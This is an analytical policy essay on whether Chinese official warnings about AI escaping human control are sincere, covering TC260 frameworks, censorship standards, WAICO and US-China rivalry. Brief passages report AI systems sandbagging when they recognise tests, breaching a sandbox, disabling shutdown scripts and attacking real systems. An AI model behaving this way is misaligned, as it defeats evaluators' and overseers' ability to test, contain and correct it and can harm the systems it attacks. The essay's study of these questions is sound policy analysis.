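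*Shikong*, "loss of control", is narrower but has no settled meaning either. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, finds no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing and proposes his own in the Tsinghua CISS glossary. He says control is lost when a system fails to pursue the goals people intended, or when people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Either condition is enough, so a delivery robot that turned down the wrong street would qualify even if its owner could switch it off at once.

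TC260 uses *shikong* loosely too. In Version 2.0, it applied the word to terrorists learning from a model how to make nuclear or biological weapons, which is misuse. In Version 3.0, it applied it to one warehouse robot malfunctioning and disrupting the others. Counting uses of *shikong* in Chinese documents would therefore be as misleading as counting uses of "safety".

The Party's leading theoretical journal published an essay on the subject the day before Xi spoke in Shanghai. Arcesati reads it as leaning towards a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgment and power. Someone who let a chatbot make all his decisions could lose control in this sense even if the chatbot did everything he asked.

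### Do China's leaders share alignment researchers' worry?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They worry that a capable system might pursue other goals, hide this from its developers and resist correction. Arcesati finds it unclear from Xi's speech and other policy signals whether China's leaders share this worry. Version 3.0, published about two months after the speech, gives some reason to think the regulator's experts do, since it mentions a problem that alignment researchers study: a model performing badly on purpose because it has recognised a test. But the Party's leaders did not write the document, and Xi has said nothing as specific in public.

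Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, argues against assuming that China and the West mean the same thing by AI safety. His main evidence is a generative AI standard that the CAC released in March 2025 and that took effect that November. It lists 31 risks for developers to guard against, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as "undermining national unity and social stability". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. Sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, test whether a model treats the promotion of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

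Colville also asked three approved Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Those from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek recommended none and gave stock praise of government policy, while Alibaba's named some but also included praise. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese pledge on AI safety in December 2024 contributed to the standard. Colville thinks this shows how those companies understood "safety" in the pledge.

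Colville is persuasive about priorities, because a company must satisfy the CAC before it can legally launch a model. He gives much less evidence about whether officials fear losing control. He shows that Chinese censorship works, but a government could want that whatever it believed about runaway AI. He also acknowledges that some of the 31 risks match international concerns, and he wrote before the second and third editions of TC260's framework appeared.

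Sheehan and Singer agree that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect that to change. But they see the second edition's attention to extreme risks as an attempt to prepare for large-scale dangers. They also suggest that the two concerns may be linked, because AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control as well. If a developer loses control of a model, censors can no longer rely on the developer to restrict its output. A government preoccupied with political control therefore has a selfish reason to fear the same failure as alignment researchers, even if it shares none of their other values.

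In The Standard's version of the same Reuters report, Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said Chinese and American experts largely agree on what the risks are but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". Chinese policymakers tend to treat AI as powerful but governable, and expect standards, regulation and state oversight to contain it. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that fits this account. The think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape control, but gave this medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term.

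That ranking could be sincere. An official who believes a danger is real but twenty years away has little reason to slow an industry today. That reasoning became harder to defend in September 2026, when TC260 reported that models had already broken into real systems.

### Do the warnings appear at home?

An audience test compares what officials tell the world with what they write in Chinese for their own agencies and companies. If Beijing warned about losing control only to impress foreigners, the warnings should be most common in statements to foreign audiences.

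The frameworks do fairly well on this test. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 released the second edition during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, although the UN General Assembly met the following week. At the UN, China instead presented a plan for spreading the use of AI in other countries. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition also came out at the opening of cybersecurity week, in Jinan. Companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped with the second edition, and Chinese standards committees have since worked from it.

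The frameworks are also meant for foreign readers. Each has an official English translation, and TC260 presented the first as a way of carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The English warnings are slightly firmer than the Chinese. In the Chinese version of the second edition, a leap in intelligence followed by a struggle for control "cannot be ruled out" (*bu paichu*, 不排除), while in the English, AI "may" undergo such leaps. In the first edition, the English wording is simply "there is a risk". A translator's habits could explain these small differences.

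Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, commented on the second edition for both foreign and Chinese readers. He told China Daily that it showed China's openness and brought the country closer to international norms. In an explainer for Chinese readers, he called its treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes because it brought existential dangers into policy. If the talk of extinction were aimed at foreigners, one would expect him to stress it to them instead, though one expert's remarks are weak evidence.

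More routine Chinese documents also mention the subject. In another issue, AI Safety in China found references to AI safety in high-level plans for public safety and emergencies, and to frontier risks in national plans for technical standards. Emergency planners have no obvious reason to impress foreign diplomats, although *anquan* alone in their plans could mean something other than preventing runaway AI. An expert's commentary on the 2025 framework, published on the CAC's website, refers to "AI breaking loose" (Reuters's translation). In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk in their rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

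Beijing's tone towards foreigners depends partly on who is giving the warning. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development of the most capable models. A China Daily editorial dismissed this as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's version of the Reuters report. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering". Asked again about the American warnings the next day, he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". He also promoted Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" and TC260's new framework, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026).

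Guo's two answers are good evidence that Chinese officials use these warnings to position China abroad. He objected to American companies leading the discussion, then offered China's own version of the same concern. But positioning abroad cannot explain the Chinese standards work, so it is hard to defend the claim that Beijing's warnings are purely for foreigners.

Warnings meant for a domestic audience can still be insincere, because Chinese agencies also compete with each other. Geopolitechs observes that the CAC has been slow to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and argues that annual frameworks help the agency maintain its influence. That motive could explain a new warning every September. But it would give the CAC less reason to ask how a model might cheat on its tests, unless the agency's experts thought the question mattered.

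### The scientists, and why the language sharpened

Much of the official vocabulary resembles language Chinese scientists were already using. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, and Xue Lan, a policy scholar there, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Xue also chaired the science ministry's expert committee whose 2021 phrase, "always under human control", Xi later adopted. Yi Zeng, who in 2023 warned the UN Security Council of human extinction, has helped make the danger familiar to diplomats.

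Those three are better known abroad than most of their colleagues. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* looks instead at Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, who have expressed many of their views in Chinese, often to entirely Chinese audiences, so they were probably not mainly trying to reassure the West. In 2021 Huang, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote with six colleagues about the risks of artificial general intelligence and named "uncontrollability of consciousness" as one source of danger. TC260's early warnings about self-aware machines use similar language, though this does not prove that the committee took it from them.

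Scientists have their own motives, and some do more about the danger than others. Zhang, one of the founders of AI research in China, is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security. Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou argues that safety should advance as fast as capability, and he directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. The scientists also use terms as loosely as the officials do. When Zhang said in 2022 that "We have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary," he was talking about how hard it is to govern the behaviour of neural networks.

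Sources disagree about how much officials listen to scientists. Geopolitechs argues that many academic debates about AI have had limited influence on policy. Yet TC260's second edition acknowledges help from leading laboratories and universities, so at least some researchers can put their concerns directly into an official text. According to Logogram, scientists are freest to speak before the leadership has settled its view. Their early warnings are therefore better evidence of the advice officials were receiving at the time than anything scientists have said since Xi supplied a slogan.

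Scientists had been warning for years before Xi gave the subject this much attention, so their influence does not explain the timing. Lu's point about Chinese models nearing the frontier fits the timing better. She adds that China's leaders now have more reason to show that they share foreign concerns about AI, such as those of the more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state who called for binding international limits in 2025. She thinks this is especially true in markets where adoption will affect global AI competition.

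Lu's account explains Xi's new emphasis better than it explains the origin of the warnings. TC260 had already described AI seizing control in September 2024, almost two years before the Shanghai speech. Chinese progress in AI has since made the problem more immediate. In August 2026 researchers reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had breached a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, at the UK's AI Security Institute. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape from sandboxes and attack real systems. TC260 published its description of such attacks two weeks later.

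Soon after Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote that she expected it to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Those measures would delay Chinese products, whereas TC260's advice has not obliged anyone to delay a product.

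## Are the warnings a bid to lead global AI governance?

China published principles for AI in October 2023, and by July 2026 it was hosting an international AI organisation in Shanghai. One interpretation is that its warnings about losing control of AI were part of a bid to lead global AI governance, and that American warnings during the Biden years served a similar purpose.

There is a strong argument that China's warnings are a bid to lead global AI governance. American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese companies, and Chinese officials have long complained that rich countries write the rules for new technology without them. China therefore stands to gain from any forum where every state has a vote. Warning that AI might escape human control gives Beijing a respectable reason to demand such a forum, because no country could deal with that risk alone. The warning may also reassure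 foreign buyers who distrust Chinese software. And Beijing gives up little by issuing it as long as no Chinese laboratory has to act on it.

The United States has the opposite advantage, because its laboratories build most of the leading models. A worldwide effort to prevent disasters from such models would rely on American companies and testers. Other governments would need them for access to the models and would probably copy their tests. The effort would also make restrictions on selling chips to China look less like protectionism.

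Dong Ting of Tsinghua University generalizes this argument in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025). Dong points out that the effects of a nuclear weapon can be measured, but nobody can prove whether the worst danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a machine takeover. Whoever persuades the world to accept one answer also determines whose expertise it needs. American talk of existential risk presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Europe emphasizes ethics, which suits its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which implies that a few rich countries should not manage it alone.

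Dong's description of the United States was already out of date when it appeared in September 2025. By then the Trump administration had dropped most of its predecessor's language about catastrophic risk, although American companies still led the field. That change is hard to explain if governments choose which risks to warn about to suit their strengths. No evidence could contradict the theory if it counted both warnings and silence as strategy, for instance by holding that Trump had found a more profitable use for the same strengths. Dong doesn't go that far, and says that technical research and practical safeguards are essential however anyone defines the risks.

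### What China offers other governments

For the most part, Beijing's warnings about AI don't feature heavily in its appeals to other governments, which suggests that winning followers isn't their main purpose.

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The fifth of its eleven points, on testing and grading risks, includes a clause calling for AI to remain under human control. That clause takes up sixteen of the Chinese text's roughly 1,400 characters, or about 1%. Three other points make up about a quarter of the text. They call for respect for other countries' sovereignty, an equal right for every state to develop AI whatever its social system, and a stronger voice for developing countries. They also condemn "exclusive" groupings and the malicious cutting of supply chains.

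In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. It covers training, infrastructure and closing the gap between rich and poor countries, and has no passage on AI escaping control. More than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published a year later, has thirteen sections, and only the tenth is about safety. In that section, China calls for risk assessments, testing and emergency responses. Most of the others are about innovation, infrastructure, data, energy, technical standards and help for poorer countries.

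By July 2026 the balance had shifted a little. About an eighth of the English text of Xi's speech in Shanghai is about safety in some sense, including his call to forestall loss of control. About a fifth describes what China has done for other countries or will do next. Xi made three offers for the following five years:

- 5,000 places for people from developing countries on AI training courses and seminars;
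- six centres for applying AI, with the African Union, the Arab League, the BRICS group of emerging economies, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and the regional associations of South-East Asia and of Latin America and the Caribbean;
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather.

The training offer is less generous than it sounds, because each country would get about eight places a year if China spread them evenly over some 130 developing countries. Xi did not say that any of the three offers would help governments test models or prepare for an AI that stopped obeying its operators.

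| Text | On safety and control | On access, capacity and sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | One clause on human control, about 1% of the text | Three of eleven points, about a quarter of the text |
| China's UN resolution, July 2024 | Nothing on AI escaping control | Nearly all of it |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | One of thirteen sections | Most of the other sections, together with innovation |
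| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | About an eighth, on safety of every kind | About a fifth, on Chinese help for other countries alone |

Chinese scholars see the same priorities. In *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yao and colleagues (2026) write that safety is still a baseline issue, but that capacity, access and industrial uses have become more prominent in the international debate. They also argue that cooperation with poorer countries must go beyond selling equipment, giving access to platforms and running short courses, and must not create a new form of technological dependence. This warning applies closely to Xi's offers.

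China's bid to lead is therefore real, but it relies much more on offering access to AI than on raising fears about it. Chinese officials wrote about models disabling their own shutdown scripts in a technical framework for Chinese developers and regulators, while China's message to Laos and Kenya was mostly about training and infrastructure. This gives little support to the idea that Beijing invented the danger to attract followers. It is consistent with Xiaomeng Lu's more modest suggestion, in the DigiChina collection, that a country hoping to lead has to show that it shares other people's concerns. On that account, China needed to voice the concern to be considered as a leader, and sixteen characters may have been enough to do so.

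### A headquarters in Shanghai

The largest result of this diplomacy is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Eight more had joined by the end of the month. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a project that represents Europe's standards bodies in China, lists all 37 countries. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Iran, but no member of the G7 or the European Union.

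By November, 38 countries had signed the agreement. That month, the standing committee of China's legislature approved it. China was the first founding member to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and the organisation was not yet fully operational. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reported that Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decree that took effect on 26 November.

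WAICO's Council takes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC's account mentions no power to inspect a laboratory, demand information from a company or limit which models anyone may train. WAICO's three priorities are building AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI and development. Its aims include safe and trustworthy AI, but none of these priorities is specifically about safety.

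Its finances are harder to judge. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement, gives no budget or funding sources. If China pays for nearly everything, it will have more influence over the staff and the programme than its single seat on the Council suggests.

WAICO also differs from what China first asked for. In 2023 Beijing supported talks about an international AI body "within the framework of the United Nations". WAICO promises to support the UN but is independent of it, and China hosts it in Shanghai and is the keeper of its treaty. If China cared only about having some global body, it would have less reason to prefer one on its own soil.

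Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's collection, calls WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over governance and "a pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack". (The Global South is roughly the world's developing countries, and a stack is all the technology from chips to applications.) She thinks Xi is betting that countries that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules made elsewhere will find a Chinese alternative attractive. China's earlier attempts to found bodies for governing technology had little success. Schaefer considers this offer better than most, but wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before she would believe in it. The nine countries that had joined by November hardly provide that range.

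Malaysia shows how the route she describes could work. According to Yao and colleagues, a Malaysian company already runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models, and a national laboratory adapts models from another Chinese developer, Z.ai. They call these projects "sovereign" AI because Malaysia controls the data and the local versions. But a government that runs its own copy of a Chinese model may still need Chinese suppliers for the next one.

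Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, explains why the appeal may work anyway. Policymakers in Washington tend to dismiss Xi's talk of cultural diversity and injustice, but he is addressing other countries. Most of them have no leading AI laboratory and have good reason to fear exclusion, so an offer to include them is attractive. But Costigan also thinks China's claim to belong to the developing world is becoming less credible as it grows richer and more powerful, and she doubts that its promises of diversity would survive a conflict with its political interests. Taiwan, for example, is building a language model on its own government data and indigenous languages so that it can rely less on Chinese models. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project, despite its calls for respect for other cultures.

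China has gained at least some prestige so far. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, and that Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership. Some Western observers have treated WAICO as a show. The Business Times' *Waico*, a commentary published in Singapore, argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. If thirty governments train their officials in Shanghai and buy compatible systems, they may adopt Chinese standards without anyone voting for them.

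Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry said the country's approval of the agreement showed "sincere will" and "firm commitment", according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026, in Italian). This is fair evidence that Beijing wants the organisation to exist, but not that it fears losing control of AI.

### Washington's two bids

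Under Biden, the United States made warnings a larger part of its own campaign. Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in London on the eve of the main talks at Bletchley. She announced an American AI safety institute, said that the United States could build a global consensus as no other country could, and offered its domestic policies as a model. In November 2024 the administration hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco. Its founding members were nine countries and the European Union. China was not among them, which fits its complaint about exclusive clubs. But Kenya was, and it has since joined WAICO as well.

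These efforts suited a country with the best laboratories, as Dong's theory predicts. But Harris used the London speech to widen the discussion beyond frontier models. She argued that faulty algorithms and fake images could be "existential" for the people they hurt, which gave the leading laboratories no special role.

At the UN, the American approach looked much like China's. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It encourages human oversight of automated decisions, but most of it is about development, human rights and the digital gap between countries, and it does not describe AI escaping control. China co-sponsored it, and four months later the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution. Both governments evidently thought that poorer countries cared more about access to AI than about losing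 control of it. The resolutions are not binding, so each government risked very little by supporting its rival's text.

Trump kept the aim of leading but dropped most of the warnings. On 23 July 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI exports programme. Under it, groups of companies put together packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications, and the government helps promote and finance the sales. Its stated purpose is to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. With the two countries' roles reversed, this is very close to what Schaefer thinks China wants from WAICO, which Li Qiang proposed three days after Trump's order.

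The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group formed in late 2025 to secure supply chains for AI. Its members include Japan, Britain, Australia and India. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, Associated Press). Pax Silica is about materials and manufacturing, and its work does not depend on anyone believing that AI could run out of control.

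Trump's approach makes it harder to explain Washington's warnings as a whole as a bid to lead global AI governance. His administration has shown that a government can compete for influence over AI by selling it, while saying very little about losing control of it. Biden's officials could have done the same, but they spent years on tests and summits. This suggests that at least some of them believed the risk was real, though they may also have thought that an emphasis on safety would appeal more to European allies.

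### Accusations of bad faith

Each government has accused the other side of hiding its real motives. When the heads of three American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, *China Daily* described the appeal as a "coordinated play", which was one of the milder responses. The same editorial compared their plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", CNA reported. *Global Times*, a more combative state newspaper, called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War playbook" and claimed its true purpose was to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and shut China out of global governance.

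*Global Times* dismissed loss of control as a pretext when Americans cited it as a reason to slow down, but then treated it as a genuine danger when arguing for China's inclusion. It said that excluding China would "significantly increase" the risk of losing control of AI. The editorial is better evidence of how useful the phrase has become than of what anyone in Beijing believes. It also came from a newspaper rather than a ministry, and it was responding to companies, whose interests differ from those of the US government.

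American accusations are more often about theft and influence. Politicians and several AI companies, including Anthropic, say that Chinese developers have copied American models through illicit "distillation", training their own models on the American models' answers. Ng and Chan report that Beijing calls the charge "groundless". In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and aims to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

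Even if all these charges were true, they would not show that either government's warnings were false. A company that copied a rival's model could still lose control of the copy. But the charges do make cooperation harder, because officials who expect a trick will look for one in any proposal. If Washington proposed limits on the largest training runs, Beijing would probably see an attempt to freeze the American lead, and if Beijing proposed them, many in Washington would suspect a plan to catch up.

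### From benefit to motive

People who see China's warnings as a bid for leadership usually reason that because China gains influence by warning about AI, it warns in order to gain influence. This reasoning is weak because a government can benefit from a warning and also believe it. Beijing will win goodwill by giving 30 countries MAZU, a system that warns of storms, and it surely wants that goodwill, but nobody concludes that Chinese officials don't believe the storms are real.

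Yao and colleagues say that China and the United States both try to settle their AI tests, compliance templates and risk categories at home, then promote them abroad for a "first-mover" advantage. Because that advantage comes from other countries copying the rules, a country would promote a useless test as readily as a good one.

Proposing a rule that bound its own laboratories as tightly as its rival's would be stronger evidence that a government believes its warnings. If China proposed letting foreign inspectors examine Moonshot and DeepSeek on the same terms as OpenAI, for example, it would gain some prestige, but it would also expose commercial secrets and perhaps embarrassing failures. CNA reports that China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing, and has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic has advocated. There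 are respectable reasons to prefer China's system, so this is only weak evidence against its sincerity.

China has made some demands on its own companies. Its May 2026 rules for AI agents require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and officials have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Neither measure does much for China's standing in countries such as Brazil or Laos, so a bid for global leadership explains them poorly. They may serve domestic aims other than preventing loss of control, such as protecting consumers or keeping the industry under supervision.

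A warning would also be informative if it undercut what the government was offering other countries. China's best offer to the developing world is a powerful model that anyone can download. In Shanghai, Xi repeated his support for open source, and Schaefer thinks the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. If Xi had told the same audience that some models were too dangerous to publish and that Chinese companies would have to withhold them, he would have disappointed the governments he was courting. TC260's description of models breaking out of their test environments would have been more informative if it had named Kimi K3 instead of leaving readers to think of American models.

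An American equivalent would be the exports programme refusing to supply an ally with a model that had resisted shutdown in tests, even though the ally could then buy one from China.

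## Does development come first in Chinese AI policy?

Chinese officials usually promise in public both to build AI and to keep it safe, in line with a Communist Party doctrine called "coordinating development and security" (*tongchou fazhan he anquan*, 统筹发展和安全). The doctrine applies to the whole economy, and the Party adopted it before Xi first called for AI to stay under human control. Officials can follow it easily when the two aims agree. The subordination reading is about what they do when more of one means less of the other.

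### A doctrine with two aims

In October 2020 the Party's Central Committee made the doctrine part of its guiding thought for the next five-year plan, according to Jie Dalei's *理论视野下的安全与发展* ("Security and development in theoretical perspective"). The minister of state security, Chen (2026), writes in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* that the Committee has since also named it as a principle for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030.

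"Security" in this doctrine mostly concerns things other than AI. It includes political security, which in practice means the Party's hold on power. In May 2023, Xi chaired a meeting that called for efforts to "safeguard political security" and improve the security governance of AI, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China*. Chen warned in September 2026 that AI could threaten Party rule directly and called for more Party control over it, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). So even when Beijing puts security above growth, it may not be thinking about losing control of AI.

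Some official texts rank the two aims. A commentary in the state-run *Economic Daily*, summarised by the Indian research centre CCAS, made development the top priority and said security's role was to create "favourable conditions for development".

TC260's position is less clear. In a single sentence at the start of Framework 3.0, the committee gives equal weight to development and security, calls AI innovation and development the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*, 第一要务), and calls preventing AI risks the "starting point and end goal". An official could quote that sentence to support either approving or blocking a risky model.

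The committee advises regulators to tolerate new technology and leave companies room to make and correct mistakes, for example in "regulatory sandboxes", where firms try out products under supervision. It still wants regulators to act promptly against dangers to the public, national security or human survival. Leaving room for mistakes is sensible for a faulty chatbot but less so for a model that can copy itself, because its developer may not get the chance to correct anything.

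Officials from other agencies have used both versions. China Daily (2025) reported that Li Mingzheng, the vice-minister of justice, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that China must advance development and security "in a coordinated way". *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025) reported that Wu Dong, chief engineer of the CAC, said at the same event that China would continue to prioritise AI development under the 15th Five-Year Plan. Wu's remark is more revealing because the CAC regulates AI.

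### The "greatest insecurity" slogan

People who favour growth put it more bluntly: *bu fazhan shi zuida de bu anquan* (不发展是最大的不安全), or "lack of development is the greatest insecurity". It is unclear who coined the phrase, and it should not be quoted as Xi's position on AI. An early example of the exact Chinese wording is in the title of the AI scholar Zhang Linghan's article on China's new rules for generative AI, published in the magazine *Caijing* on 14 July 2023. Singer and Sheehan (2025) say in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that people in Party circles often use the phrase, but they name no leader who has.

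Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, had made the same argument that March. He rejected the open letter calling for a six-month pause and wrote on social media that not developing such models would be the biggest risk to security (Liu, 2023, *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*). Later that year, however, he advised Chinese organisations to keep large language models "in a cage" while they were first adopting them (Shen, *Chinese tech entrepreneur says large language models should be 'kept in a cage'*).

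As Donald Trump prepared to return to office, the economist Zhang Ming used a version of the slogan to protest against excessive concern with security. He said that for a large developing country, "development is the greatest security", according to Pearls and Irritations' *Deputy Director of CASS Institute of Finance warns against excessive security concerns*. He was talking about the economy in general, but he would have had little reason to complain unless security concerns were prevailing in some policy debates.

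The slogan was still in use in October 2026, when it headlined Caixin's interview with the scientist Gong Ke, *对话龚克* (2026). About 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had just called for an international body to coordinate safeguards for AI that can carry out cyberattacks. Gong said that people could not demand absolute safety before moving forward. He preferred to build ethical rules into the engineering and monitor models throughout their life cycle.

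None of these four people runs a ministry. The slogan is decent evidence of how people near Chinese policy think, but Wu's remark and TC260's "first priority" are better evidence of the policy itself.

### AI Plus and Xi's speech

The AI Plus Initiative is China's campaign to put AI into traditional industries and public services. In mid-2025 the Carnegie Endowment paper described it as a "policy meme" rather than a plan, since it gave ministries no specific duties. It was useful as a signal from national leaders, which made it easier for officials across the country to find money for AI. Liaoning, a province in the north-east, responded by promising an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Doctors used DeepSeek's models to help plan treatment, and officials used them to look for missing people.

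Some Chinese scholars argued that this "addition" of AI needed a matching "subtraction" of unsafe practices and ungoverned experiments. Local officials have less incentive to subtract than to add, because they can report 100 billion yuan to Beijing, but there is no obvious way to count accidents that didn't happen.

Xi has tried to restrain AI development in the provinces, though not out of fear of AI. In July 2025 he asked officials whether every province should really be developing AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu 2025) places his question in a wider Chinese debate about duplicated projects, bad debts, exaggerated claims and lost jobs. Existential risk comes up too, but most of the sceptics Fu quotes worry instead that AI will disappoint.

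Development also came first, though not by much, in Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai. The first of his four points was about innovation and industry and the second was about safety. In the English text, they run to 106 and 101 words. He uses the last 26 words of the safety point to complain about countries that overstretch national security, which leaves 75 on safety itself. The gap is wider in his account of China's own record, where he devotes 108 words to the five-year plan, AI Plus, and industries worth at least a trillion yuan, then 65 to keeping AI safe and controllable.

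Word counts are a crude measure, and speakers often put good news first. Xi's metaphor may be better evidence. He wants the "fine steed" of AI to gallop with "both speed and stability". Like Ding's driving metaphor at Davos, this presents control as a way to go fast.

### Does Beijing tighten control when it feels strong?

Singer and Sheehan argue that the balance between growth and control moves in cycles. China's leaders loosen controls to help companies catch up when they feel technologically weak, and tighten them when they feel strong. The economy also matters, because leaders can crack down more easily during a boom. The table summarises their four periods.

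| Period | Technological confidence | Economy | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Low; China is catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Loose, with heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | High; Chinese firms dominate facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Tight, with large fines and new rules for algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Low, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; high youth unemployment | Looser, with softened rules for generative AI |
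| From early 2025 | High, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak; investment in AI start-ups falls | Undecided in July 2025 |

The authors say that confidence and the economy used to move together, which made Beijing's choices fairly predictable, and that the two diverged in 2025. Their first period doesn't quite fit, because growth was healthy while China felt behind, and control was loose. Confidence matches the level of control in all three completed periods, and the economy matches it in only two. Confidence therefore looks like the better guide, although three periods are very few, and China also had few AI rules before 2020 because the technology was new.

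If Beijing tightens control over AI when it feels confident, it should have done so in 2026, as Chinese models came close to the frontier. If it also needs a strong economy before tightening, it should have stayed lenient while the economy was weak.

China tightened its AI policy slightly in 2026. Xi gave safety more prominence, the CAC and two other agencies issued their rules for AI agents, and officials began drafting a mandatory standard. But TC260's framework remained voluntary, with development as its first priority. Nothing resembled the period from 2020 to 2022, when officials halted the stock market listing of the finance company Ant at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. This fits the confidence version better than the alternative, but only loosely.

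If Beijing had tightened AI policy more harshly, that would not have shown that it feared losing control of AI, either. The "control" in the Carnegie argument is mainly the Party's control over information and companies. A confident government may want that control whatever it thinks about AI. Xiaomeng Lu's explanation, that better models bring the danger closer, also predicts more caution in 2026.

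The content of new rules can help distinguish these explanations. Leaders who were only feeling confident would likely increase censorship and supervision of companies, while leaders who feared runaway AI would likely write rules about systems that escape or resist correction. The May rules on misbehaving agents fit the second explanation better than the rules of the earlier crackdown do.

The cycle makes Beijing's caution hard to rely on. If Chinese laboratories fell behind again, the leadership would have a reason to relax its rules when the most advanced AI, wherever it was built, was more dangerous than before.

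### When the two aims collided

The best-documented dispute over AI policy in China ended in favor of growth. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that would have made developers guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars proposed softer wording at roundtables and in articles, and Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot a month before the draft, lobbied quietly. The final version in July adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, signed it second, after the CAC. Beijing also put off a comprehensive AI law in the same period.

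An impossible standard had been dropped for the sake of growth, but the CAC kept control of political content. It registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, and sent teams to check how models answered sensitive questions.

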